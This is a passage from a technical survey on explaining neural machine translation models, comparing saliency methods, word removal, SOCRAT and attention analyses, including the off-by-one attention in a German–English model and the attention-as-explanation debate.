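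A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Suppose that the probability of a feminine noun is 1/(1 + exp(−7x)), where x is 1 if "she" is present and 0 if it is absent. The probability is 0.999 with the pronoun and 0.5 without it, so removing the pronoun lowers the probability by 0.499. But gradient times input is only 0.006, because the curve is almost flat at x = 1. This is called saturation, and it occurs because the pronoun has already had nearly its full effect.

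Taking the gradient of the log-odds solves this example, because the log-odds are 7x and have a slope of 7 everywhere, but it doesn't help when the flat region lies deeper inside the network. Integrated gradients are a more general remedy. As *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) describes, this method adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one. In this example, the total from x = 0 to x = 1 is 0.499.

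The gradient can also fluctuate from one point to the next. The function x + 0.01 sin(100x) never departs from a straight line of slope 1 by more than 0.01, but its own slope swings between 0 and 2. Smilkov and colleagues found similar swings in an image classifier. They moved from one picture to another that people could not tell apart, and the gradient for a single pixel changed considerably on the way. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the saliency over noisy copies of the input:

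SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ)

M is the saliency score, n is the number of copies, and each εᵢ is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For the wavy function, averaging over 30 copies with σ = 0.15 usually gives a slope within about 0.13 of the correct value of 1. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye, since nobody knew which pixels the classifier used.

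Ding and colleagues added the noise to the word embeddings, using σ = 0.15 and 30 noisy copies. The noise mattered most for their Transformer, where it raised the saliency of the source word *wir* for its translation "we" from very low to the highest in the sentence. Too much noise made the scores almost random.

They also hoped that SmoothGrad would reduce saturation. It can, but only if the noise reaches a part of the curve that is not flat. In the pronoun example, the same noise raises the average slope from 0.006 to about 0.011, still far below the true effect of 0.499.

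### Removing words one at a time

Removal measures a large change directly, with no straight-line approximation. The tester takes out one source word, has the model score the same translation again, and records how the probability of each target word changes. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, express the result as a change in log-odds, using logarithms to base 2:

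WEᵢ = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without feature i)

Here c is the predicted class, which in translation is the target word. The value is positive if the feature was evidence for c and negative if it was evidence against c. In these units, a fall in the probability of c from 0.80 to 0.60 is 1.415.

The formula does not define "without". Deleting a word shifts every later word and often breaks the grammar. Replacing it with an unknown-word symbol or a zero vector keeps the positions but may give the model an input unlike anything in its training data. Zintgraf and colleagues, who worked with images, filled each gap with likely values sampled based on the surrounding pixels, then averaged the predictions. For text, a language model could propose words for the gap in the same way. The choice affects the scores, because if a feature is easy to guess from its neighbours, the samples reproduce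 it and it appears unimportant. With ten samples per gap, their method took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, removed words from film reviews and measured the relative change in S, the negative log probability of the correct label. A word's importance is (S without the word − S)/S, with the sign chosen so that useful words score positive. Negative scores pointed to words that misled the model. For example, the model misclassified "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" because of "bonehead", which scored −0.82.

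Dividing by S makes these scores hard to compare between models, because S is close to zero when a model is confident. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.50 gives an importance of 68, but a fall from 0.60 to 0.30 gives only 1.4. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in Li and colleagues' best model and 3.3 in their simplest. They attribute such differences to the better model's greater sensitivity to sentiment words, but some of the gap may come from the division.

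Redundant cues cause a bigger problem. In "The librarian said that she would bring her books", the model may be able to infer the gender from either pronoun. Removing one leaves the other, so both score near zero although together they determine the noun's gender in the translation. *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019) found evidence of this limitation in Chinese–English translation. Scores from removing single words best predicted the damage from masking one word, but integrated gradients did better when two or more words were masked together. Testing every combination is not feasible, since a 20-word sentence has more than a million.

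Removing parts of the input also cannot reveal a cue for something the model does by default. When Conti and colleagues blanked out the most important 5% of a recording, their English–French model switched over 70% of feminine words to masculine, counting only cases where it still produced one of the two forms. The rate of switching from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%. They suggest that the model uses the masculine unless something triggers the feminine, so there would be no masculine cue to remove, but they did not test this explanation.

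### Separating the source from the words already translated

So far the scores have concerned the source sentence. A tester may also want to know how much the source contributes compared with the prefix, meaning the words the decoder has already written. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, measure this by adding noise to one of the two while leaving the other untouched. They scale the noise to each word, with a standard deviation of λ times the length of its embedding, and set λ to 1%. After N noisy runs, the contribution of the source to a target word is the variance of that word's probability:

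C_S = (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

Here pₙ is the probability in run n and p̄ is the mean over all runs. The contribution of the prefix, C_T, uses the same formula, with noise added only to the prefix.

The results for a German–English model match intuition in several examples. "Gentlemen" after "ladies and" depended heavily on the prefix, as did "by" after "begin". When the model wrote the name *Burtone* in three pieces, the first depended almost entirely on the German, while later pieces also depended on the ones before. To find which prefix words mattered, Ferrando and Costa-jussà extended SmoothGrad to the prefix, averaging the length of the gradient over the noisy copies. "Ladies" scored highly when the model predicted "gentlemen", as did "thanking" when it predicted "for".

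Because the noise is so small, the Taylor expansion shows roughly what the variance measures:

C_S ≈ λ² Σⱼ ‖xⱼ‖² ‖∇ⱼp‖²

The sum runs over the source words, ‖xⱼ‖ is the length of word j's embedding, and ‖∇ⱼp‖ is the length of the gradient for it. For the earlier word with gradient (0.2, −0.1) and embedding (1, 2), the variance is 0.0001 × 5 × 0.05 = 0.000025, so the standard deviation is 0.005. The word gets a nonzero score here, although gradient times embedding gave it zero. But the variance doesn't show the direction of the effect, and it saturates just as the gradient does.

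A low source contribution can also be misleading. Once the model has written *la*, the prefix largely determines *bibliotecaria*, so the noun may appear to depend little on the English source. The English pronoun may still have determined the noun's gender by determining *la*. Adding noise to the source while keeping the prefix fixed measures only the source's direct effect on the noun.

### SOCRAT

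All the saliency methods above need at least the model's probabilities, which commercial translation services often do not provide. *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) introduces SOCRAT, a method that needs only the model's translations. It has four steps.

The first is to produce variants of the source sentence with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on ordinary text. Its encoder turns the sentence into a normal distribution over vectors, and its decoder turns any vector drawn from that distribution back into a sentence. A scaling parameter α widens the distribution, which makes the variants more diverse but less coherent. For "Students said they looked forward to his class", the variants ranged from "Students said they looked around to his class" to "What having they: visit to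 his language?".

The system under test then translates every variant, 100 per sentence in the translation experiments. For each word j of the original translation, SOCRAT fits a logistic regression that predicts whether the word also appears in the translation of a variant:

P(word j appears) = 1/(1 + exp(−Σᵢ θᵢⱼ φᵢ))

φᵢ is 1 if the variant still contains source word i and 0 if it does not. Each coefficient θᵢⱼ is therefore a change in log-odds, as in the pronoun example, but estimated from many edits at once. The regression is Bayesian, so it also gives a margin of uncertainty for each coefficient, which is wide for words that the variants seldom drop.

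The last step builds a graph with the source and target words as nodes and the coefficients as the weights of the links between them. An optimisation program divides the graph into groups by cutting links with as little total weight as possible. It allows for some coefficients being at the unfavourable end of their margins, so that a few uncertain links do not determine the grouping. The user sees groups of source words with the target words that depend on them, starting with the group most weakly linked to the rest.

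SOCRAT uses only a system's inputs and outputs, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could apply it to Microsoft's commercial service and even to a human translator. They also checked it on a model with a planted bias. But the regression records only which original words are missing, not what replaced them or the word order. In the variant "Producers said they looked forward to his cities", it attributes any effect of "cities" to the absence of "class". If a synonym replaces a word in the translation, the regression treats the original word as missing. Because it adds up the effects of single words, it also cannot fully represent redundant cues.

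At the opposite extreme, a tester with full access can measure the response inside the network. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) put a wrong article, preposition or noun number into source sentences and compared the encoder's vectors for the wrong words with those for the correct ones. The distance generally shrank from layer to layer, so the encoder was partly correcting the error. By masking one attention head at a time, they also identified the heads that moved the vectors closer to the correct form. A translation can still change when the distance is small. Before the models were fine-tuned on sentences with errors, the errors lowered every model's score on COMET, a trained quality metric, by at least 0.66 points.

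### Access, cost and blind spots

The table compares the methods for a source sentence and a translation of 20 words each. A scoring is one pass through the model with the translation fixed, and it gives the probabilities of all 20 target words. A gradient needs a separate backward pass for each target word but covers all source words at once.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main blind spots |
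|---|---|---|---|
| Changed output | Translations | 2 translations | Responses too weak to change a word |
| Change in log-odds | Word probabilities | 2 scorings | Anything the edit does not touch |
| Gradient times embedding | Gradients | 1 scoring, 20 backward passes | Saturation, local fluctuations |
| SmoothGrad, 30 copies | Gradients | 30 scorings, 600 backward passes | Saturation beyond the reach of the noise |
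| Single-word removal | Word probabilities | 21 scorings | Redundant cues, defaults |
| Source and prefix noise, N runs each | Embeddings and word probabilities | 2N scorings | Direction of the effect, saturation |
| SOCRAT | Translations | 100 translations, plus training the autoencoder | Replacement words, word order, joint effects |

The number of scorings grows quickly if the tester edits both sides. *Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment* (2021) tried removing a source word and a target word together, which takes 400 scorings for a sentence of this size.

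If the tester already has a phenomenon in mind, the change in log-odds across a minimal pair is the most direct measure, because it captures the effect of the specific edit being tested. Saliency and SOCRAT are better for finding phenomena to test. When either gives an unexpected word a high score, the tester can build a minimal pair around that word and measure the change in log-odds.

### Attribution for large language models

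Researchers who study large language models usually call saliency "attribution", and they still use the older methods as standards of comparison. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares its probability-based scores with gradient times input, removal and three other methods on six models. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) examines models that first label a source sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it, and it scores the parts of the prompt separately for the label and the translation. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each input word has a share.

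Plain gradients perform slightly worse than relevance propagation on these models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) took 60 real failures and masked the highest-scoring input tokens (words or pieces of words) until the model no longer preferred the wrong output. Two versions of relevance propagation succeeded in all 60 cases, and the gradient succeeded in 58 (96.7%). That difference is small, so the stronger argument against gradients is that they spread the scores over many more tokens, which makes the cause harder to locate.

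Other methods also do poorly when the evidence is spread out. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested gradients, attention and other approaches on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment, the paper's own method kept a large lead, while all the others did much worse than on tasks with concentrated evidence. The comparison covers one model and comes from the new method's developers, but it agrees with the older finding that scores for single words are a poor guide to their joint effect.

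Some comparisons between attribution methods may be unfair. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines tests that keep or drop each token with a probability based on its score. A method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text, so it can appear more faithful without ranking the tokens any better. The paper rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of input.

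When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning adds an indirect route from the prompt to the answer, much as *la* does in the librarian sentence. A score for the prompt's direct effect can therefore miss most of its influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces this influence through each generated step. In tests that removed prompt sentences in order of importance, this improved all five underlying methods in all 40 comparisons on two 8-billion-parameter models.

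## The German–English model whose attention was off by one word

Koehn and Knowles found the off-by-one attention when they compared six translation models, which translate in both directions between English and each of German, Czech and Russian. The University of Edinburgh had built the models for the WMT 2016 competition and made them public. The models are recurrent and compute a single row of attention weights for each output word. Their encoders read the source sentence both forwards and backwards.

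As a reference, Koehn and Knowles used fast-align, a statistical program that learns from large numbers of translated sentences which words tend to correspond. They trained it on the same parallel data as the translation models and then used it to align each source sentence with the model's own translation. They measured the agreement between attention and fast-align with two scores:

match score = (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢ

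probability mass score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ, with j running over the source words linked to i

N is the number of output words that fast-align links to at least one source word; the scores exclude the rest. mᵢ is 1 if the source word with the most attention is the one that fast-align links to output word i, and 0 otherwise. In the *Katze* example, the weights for "cat" were 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. If fast-align links "cat" to *Katze*, "cat" adds 1 to the first sum and 0.844 to the second. If fast-align links "cat" to *schläft*, "cat" adds 0 to the first sum and 0.042 to the second.

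The models split rare words into pieces, while fast-align works on whole words, so Koehn and Knowles added up the attention on the pieces of a source word and averaged the rows for the pieces of an output word. An output word linked to three source words, for example, counts as a match if those three received the most attention.

| Other language | Match score, into English | Match score, from English | Probability mass score, into English | Probability mass score, from English |
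|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 14.9% | 77.2% | 16.0% | 63.2% |
| Czech | 78.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| Russian | 72.5% | 73.4% | 65.0% | 64.1% |

Five of the models agree with fast-align on about three words in four, but the German–English model agrees on only one in seven. Errors by fast-align are unlikely to explain this gap, because fast-align is slightly more accurate for German–English than for English–German. Ding and colleagues cite alignment error rates of 28.4% and 32.0%, respectively, on hand-aligned sentences.

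The model's translations were good. In another experiment in the same paper, Koehn and Knowles used a German–English model from the Edinburgh collection that scored 34.5 BLEU on the WMT 2016 news test, the same as the older statistical system they compared it with. They knew of no intuitive explanation for why the attention was off by one word. They called German–English an outlier but said they had seen equally large divergences under other data conditions, so a single unlucky training run is probably not the cause.

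### Telling a shift from noise

A low match score can mean either that the attention is consistently off by one position or that it is erratic. Suppose two models translate *Der Hund jagt die Katze* as "The dog chases the cat", where each English word corresponds to the German word in the same position. The table gives the German word that receives the most attention in each model and its distance from the correct word.

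| English word | Correct link | Model A | Distance | Model B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | Der | Hund | +1 | die | +3 |
| dog | Hund | Der | −1 | jagt | +1 |
| chases | jagt | Hund | −1 | Der | −2 |
| the | die | jagt | −1 | jagt | −1 |
| cat | Katze | die | −1 | Der | −4 |

Both models have a match score of 0%. Moving every attention peak one word to the right raises model A's score to 80%, and only "The", which has no German word before it to attend to, is still wrong. The same move raises model B's score to 20%, and no other shift does better. If the peaks fell at random, the chance that a shift of one word in either direction would correct four of the five is 2 × (1/5)⁴, or about 0.3%. A consistent shift would be unmistakable in a test set of thousands of words.

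Koehn and Knowles reported scores only for the unshifted attention. Their evidence for a shift is a plot of one German–English sentence, in which all the attention peaks appear to be one position away from fast-align's links. The scores show that attention and alignment differ throughout the test set, but not that the difference is always a shift of one word. The probability mass score is at least compatible with near misses. The linked words received 16.0% of the attention, whereas evenly spread attention would put only about 3% on each word, since WMT news sentences average about 30 words.

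### What a sensitivity test would add

Koehn and Knowles compared attention with an aligner's output and did not edit any source sentences, so their experiment is not a sensitivity test and does not show which German words the model relied on.

A sensitivity test could use the same sentence. In model A, the attention for "chases" peaks on *Hund*. The tester replaces *Hund* with *Vogel* ("bird"), which has the same gender, so the article stays the same. In a separate edit, the tester replaces *jagt* with *sieht* ("sees"). If the model relies on the corresponding words, the first edit changes only "dog" to "bird", and the second changes only "chases" to "sees", so each edit is a control for the other. If the model relies on the word with the most attention, replacing *Hund* should affect "chases".

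To catch effects too small to change a word, the tester also measures the change in log-odds between "chases" and "sees" after the fixed prefix "The dog".

The high translation quality makes the first outcome more likely, because a model that took its verbs from the German nouns could hardly translate well. But average quality would not reveal a partial dependence on the wrong word, such as a verb prediction that becomes less certain whenever an unusual noun precedes the verb. A test on two hundred edited sentences could measure this, and the Edinburgh models were public, so it would have taken little work.

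### Alignment error rates in other models

Ding and colleagues, including Koehn, measured AER for attention and for SmoothGrad saliency in models they trained themselves. The models translated between English and German, French or Romanian, in both directions. The team used three kinds of network: an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, a Transformer, and a convolutional network, which combines each word with a fixed window of neighbours. They fed the models the reference translations from 508 German–English, 447 French–English and 248 Romanian–English hand-aligned sentence pairs. AER is given in per cent.

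| | German–English | English–German | French–English | English–French | Romanian–English | English–Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 42.8 | 47.5 | 38.0 | 33.7 | 47.1 | 47.0 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 31.4 | 36.8 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| Convolutional, attention | 38.5 | 40.1 | 27.4 | 23.8 | 40.9 | 38.6 |
| Convolutional, SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 33.0 | 18.1 | 21.2 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
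| Transformer, attention | 53.4 | 58.6 | 48.7 | 48.1 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 36.4 | 43.0 | 25.9 | 29.7 | 41.2 | 41.4 |

SmoothGrad has a lower AER than attention in every column. For the LSTM on German–English, it lowers AER from 42.8 to 31.4. Averaging over noisy inputs is not enough by itself, because applying it to the attention weights raised their AER to 47.3. The gradient without noise did no better, at 47.5. Ding and colleagues chose the noise settings using the Transformer on 30 of the German–English test sentences, which may slightly favour SmoothGrad for that model and language pair.

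The LSTM's predictions therefore depend on the corresponding German words more than its attention suggests. This supports the idea that a model can attend to one position and rely on another, although the LSTM is a different model from Edinburgh's. Ding and colleagues also advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods, because an alignment error may come from the model, the saliency method or the ambiguity of the alignment itself, and their experiment could not separate the three.

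The LSTM's attention does better on German–English than on English–German or either Romanian pair, so German–English is not an outlier in this table. If every word has exactly one link in both alignments, AER is 100% minus the match score, so the Edinburgh model's 14.9% would correspond to an AER of about 85%. No AER in the table is close to that, and an LSTM whose attention was consistently off by one word could not have an AER as low as 42.8%.

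Several differences between the two experiments could account for this:

- **Models.** Edinburgh trained its recurrent models for a competition, while Ding and colleagues used a ready-made configuration intended for a smaller task.
- **Data.** The Edinburgh models learned from the WMT 2016 data. Ding and colleagues had 1.9 million German–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament.
- **Translations.** Koehn and Knowles aligned the models' own output. Ding and colleagues used reference translations, which a model may consider unlikely.
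- **Reference and metric.** Koehn and Knowles counted agreement with fast-align, while AER compares attention with human links and is lenient about ambiguous ones.

The last two differences probably matter least. Ding and colleagues also let their models translate freely and compared the attention with automatic alignments, much as Koehn and Knowles did. In that test, the LSTM's AER was 33.6 for German–English and between 31.7 and 36.5 for the other five pairs. The remaining differences are the models and the training data, which changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

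In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) used data closer to that of the other 2017 experiment. They trained two recurrent German–English models on 4.2 million WMT sentence pairs and tested them on 508 hand-aligned sentences. In the first model, the decoder computes attention without information about where it attended before. In the second, each step receives the result of the previous step's attention. AER was 60% for the first model and 37% for the second, compared with 31% for GIZA++, another statistical aligner. Both models had the same training data, so the 23-point difference came from the design of the attention alone.

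Ghader and Monz found that mismatches between attention and human alignment depend on the type of word, and they do not report a consistent shift. Attention for verbs departed from the human alignment almost twice as much as attention for nouns, yet the model predicted verbs more accurately. They concluded that attention to other parts of the sentence helps with verbs. This is a good explanation for scattered mismatches on verbs, but it cannot explain a shift that affects every word, including nouns and articles.

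### Did the encoder move the information?

In *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019), Tang and colleagues suspected that a model can learn off-by-one attention if the encoder passes information about a word to a neighbouring position. In *Der Hund jagt die Katze*, the right-to-left half of the encoder has already processed *jagt* when it reaches *Hund*, so the vector at *Hund* can contain what the decoder needs to write "chases". Training does not penalise the model for taking the verb's information from the noun's position.

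*A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) reports an earlier observation that fits this account. It plots attention for an English–German and an English–French sentence, and notes that in some models the peaks are consistently shifted by one token. Both plots with the shift come from deep convolutional encoders, which also mix each word with its neighbours, so the shift is not limited to German–English or to recurrent encoders.

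Tang and colleagues tested a related prediction by removing the encoder. Their encoder-free Transformer attends directly to the source word embeddings, each combined with a vector for the word's position. Because these combined vectors contain no information about neighbouring words, attention should follow the alignment more closely. They measured AER on 508 German–English and 900 Chinese–English hand-aligned sentence pairs, using attention from the fourth of six decoder layers, which gave the best alignments.

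| | AER with encoder | AER without encoder | BLEU with encoder | BLEU without encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 0.43 | 0.41 | 32.6 | 29.5 |
| Chinese–English | 0.43 | 0.46 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The prediction held for German–English but not for Chinese–English. Both changes are small enough to be chance. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) reports that when a German–English Transformer was trained from five random starting points, the AER of its best layer had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If Tang and colleagues' models vary as much, the difference between two training runs has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, which is close to the observed differences of 2 and 3.

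Besides changing where the information is located, removing the encoder lowered translation quality by two to three BLEU and made attention more spread out in every layer. Tang and colleagues interpret this spread as the decoder compensating by gathering context that the encoder used to provide. Attention to context words raises AER, so the spread could hide an improvement from keeping each word's information in its own position.

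Even a clear result would not have settled the 2017 case. The alignment test used Transformers, which have several layers of attention and no recurrent encoder, while the Edinburgh model has one row of attention per word and an encoder that passes information along the sentence in both directions. Tang and colleagues did train recurrent models without an encoder, but for Finnish–English, and they reported only the translation quality of these models. Their ordinary German–English Transformer also had no off-by-one problem to remove, since its AER of 0.43 is far below what a consistent shift would produce.

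A direct test would run the Edinburgh model's encoder on the original sentence and on a version with *sieht* instead of *jagt*, then copy only the vector at *Hund* from the second run into the first. If "chases" changes to "sees", the decoder was getting the verb from the noun's position. If only copying the vector at *jagt* changes the verb, the encoder explanation is wrong for that sentence.

### Attention that lags one step behind

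The shift could also come from the decoder. A model computes its attention before it chooses the next word, so the weights cannot depend on which word it chooses. If two translations of a sentence first differ at the fourth word, the attention for that word is the same in both, even if the two words correspond to different parts of the source. But the decoder has just processed the third word, and its attention may still reflect that word.

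Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* to extract better alignments from Transformers. They took each word's alignment from the following step, when the decoder receives that word as input. For German–English, AER fell from 33.3 to 20.9, close to GIZA++'s 18.8. It also fell by 6 to 13 points for the seven other language pairs they tested, so the lag is general in Transformers.

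The lag depends on the layer. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* describes a German–English Transformer that has just written "a" and is about to write "student". The earlier decoder layers attend to *ein* ("a"), and the later ones attend to *Schüler* ("student"). Averaged over five training runs, the best layer had an AER of 47.7 when the researchers matched attention with the word about to be written, and 29.8 when they matched it with the word just written.

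Chen and colleagues found the same division. With the later reading, AER was 20.9 in the third of six layers but 81.5 in the last. They also trained small networks to identify words from the decoder's internal vectors. These networks recovered the word just written more than 98% of the time in every layer, but recovered the word about to be written at most 83.5% of the time.

Some of saliency's apparent advantage over attention for Transformers in Ding and colleagues' table came from the choice of layer and step. Their attention figure of 53.4 for German–English comes from the last decoder layer. Chen and colleagues obtained 33.3 from the second-to-last layer with the ordinary reading, which is already better than SmoothGrad's 36.4, and 20.9 from the best layer with the later reading.

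A lag and an encoder shift look different only when the two languages have different word orders. For *Heute jagt der Hund Katzen*, translated as "The dog chases cats today", the table shows where attention would peak if the encoder had moved each word's information one position to the left, and where it would peak if attention lagged one step behind.

| English word | Correct link | Encoder shift | Lag |
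|---|---|---|---|
| The | der | jagt | no previous word |
| dog | Hund | der | der |
| chases | jagt | Heute | Hund |
| cats | Katzen | Hund | jagt |
| today | Heute | no position to the left | Katzen |

Only "dog" gives the same result under an encoder shift and a lag. Moving each peak one German word to the right corrects four of the five words under an encoder shift, but only "dog" under a lag. Reading the attention one step later corrects all five words under a lag. German often places verbs differently from English, so a German–English test set contains many sentences that could distinguish the two explanations.

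A lag is harder to reconcile with the Edinburgh model than with a Transformer. A Transformer's early layers can attend to the German for the previous word while its later layers attend to the German for the next one, but the Edinburgh model has only one row of weights per word. If that row points to the German for the previous word, the decoder must get information about the next word another way, perhaps through the neighbouring vector, as in the encoder explanation. A lag also doesn't by itself explain why the five other Edinburgh models agree with fast-align, since their decoders compute attention in the same order. The encoder explanation doesn't account for this either, and neither Koehn and Knowles nor the later experiments resolve it.

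### Later replications

None of these later experiments reran the Edinburgh models, so the German–English result of 14.9% remains unexplained. The nearest replications, by Ghader and Monz and by Ding and colleagues, trained new recurrent models and did not find a general shift. The convolutional models and the Transformers did show one, but the Transformer result depends on which layer and step the researchers examined. The evidence suggests that off-by-one attention develops in some models during training, and it gives little reason to think the German–English pair itself causes it.

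*Salute the Classic* (2024) revisits Koehn and Knowles's six challenges with Llama 2, a decoder-only language model that the researchers trained further on German–English translation. To examine word alignment, they averaged the attention weights from all 32 layers for one sentence, *Heute gehe ich in den Park* ("Today, I'm going to the park"). Every English token tended to attend to the same German word, *in*. They concluded that extracting alignments from the attention weights of large language models is not feasible.

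One sentence and one average are weak evidence for such a general claim. Averaging over layers can hide a good alignment even in an ordinary translation model. When Chen and colleagues averaged all six layers, their German–English AER with the later reading rose from 20.9 to 54.7. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (2019) also reports error rates well above 50% after averaging all of a Transformer's attention.

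Attention in a decoder-only model can also be matched to words in two ways, because each row belongs to a position that receives one word and predicts the next. At "the", the model predicts "park", so the largest weight could reasonably fall on either *den* or *Park*. A fair replication would test each layer separately, compare its attention with the alignments for both the current and the next word, and use enough hand-aligned sentences to calculate an error rate.

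## Whether attention shows what the model uses

When attention misses the corresponding word, it may still fall on a word the model relies on, as Ghader and Monz argued for verbs. The best-known tests of this idea used text classifiers that combine a text's word vectors using attention and then output a label.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the words with the most attention should also score highly on other measures of importance, and moving the attention to different words should change the prediction. They tested both on film reviews, news articles, hospital records and other English texts, mainly with recurrent encoders that read in both directions.

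### The case against attention

For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this ranking with two others, one from gradients and one from removing words one at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and removal from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and the label. The gradient and removal rankings agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

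The encoder accounts for much of this mismatch. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the averages for gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Each vector in that encoder contains information about only one word, so a weight on its position is a weight on that word. A recurrent encoder mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, so a weight on a position is not a weight on one word alone.

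Kendall's τ may also exaggerate the disagreement, because it counts all pairs of words equally. A film review of 179 words, the average length in one of the datasets, has almost 16,000 pairs, and most of them consist of two words that hardly affect the label.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from a trained classifier's own but left its prediction almost unchanged. One negative review ended by calling the film a waste of time. The classifier put most of its attention on "waste" and its output was 0.01, close to the lowest possible score. With most of the attention on "was" instead, the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading, since the second set of weights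 would highlight "was".

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights without changing the part of the network that computes them, and had searched for new weights separately for each text. So they had not shown that any trained model would attend to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. A classifier with two labels reduces a long text to a single number, and many sets of 179 weights can produce the same number.

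Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. In one, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the model. This lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on two datasets, one of news articles and one of posts about hockey and baseball. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds.) They dropped both datasets, because attention cannot explain much in a model that does not need it. The hockey and baseball posts had also produced the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's first test.

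Another test measures how much attention varies between eight models that differ only in their random starting values. The attention hardly varied on short film reviews, but on hospital records of patients without diabetes it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights no longer looked unusual. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also reports that attention in text classifiers can be extremely unstable across ten training runs, depending on the dataset.

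Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models that made the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. The attention could not be changed as much as when Jain and Wallace altered it for one text at a time. To compare the original and new attention weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set to a simpler network that processes each word separately, and trained this network on the same task. The table gives F1 scores.

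| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simpler network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simpler network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simpler network, recurrent model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
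| Simpler network, altered model's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself. The altered model's weights were much worse than the originals on three of the four datasets, and on film reviews they were worse than equal weights. On anaemia they did as well as the originals, so for that task the test gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

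Wiegreffe and Pinter's results weaken the claim that attention is meaningless, because they show that learned attention marks words that are useful for the task. They do not show that the recurrent model itself relied on those words, since the scores come from a different network. A large weight on "waste" is therefore not proof that the word determined the label, and a tester would have to edit the review to find out whether it did.

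### Altering attention in a German–English model

A translation model chooses from tens of thousands of words rather than two labels, so changing its attention should change its output more often. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested this in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* with a recurrent German–English model. For each word of a translation, they kept the preceding words fixed, altered the attention for that step only, and checked whether the model chose the same word.

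The table shows the percentage of words that stayed the same, separately for function words, such as "the" and "is", and content words, such as "world" and "accessible".

| Change to the attention | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights so that a different position has the largest | 33 | 6 |
| Make all weights equal | 53 | 11 |
| Remove the largest weight | 52 | 15 |
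| Same word after at least one of these three changes | 68 | 21 |
| Keep only the largest weight | 71 | 83 |
| Keep the largest weight and make the others equal | 86 | 86 |
| Set all weights to zero | 9 | 0 |

For about two function words in three (68%), the model could make the same choice without its original attention peak. It is therefore unsafe to treat the most attended German word as the reason for an English "of". Moradi and colleagues suggest that function words depend more on the English words already written. Only about one content word in five (21%) could be preserved in the same way. For the rest, each of the three changes led to a different word, so the attention did affect the choice. Both percentages are minimums, because other attention weights might have preserved more words.

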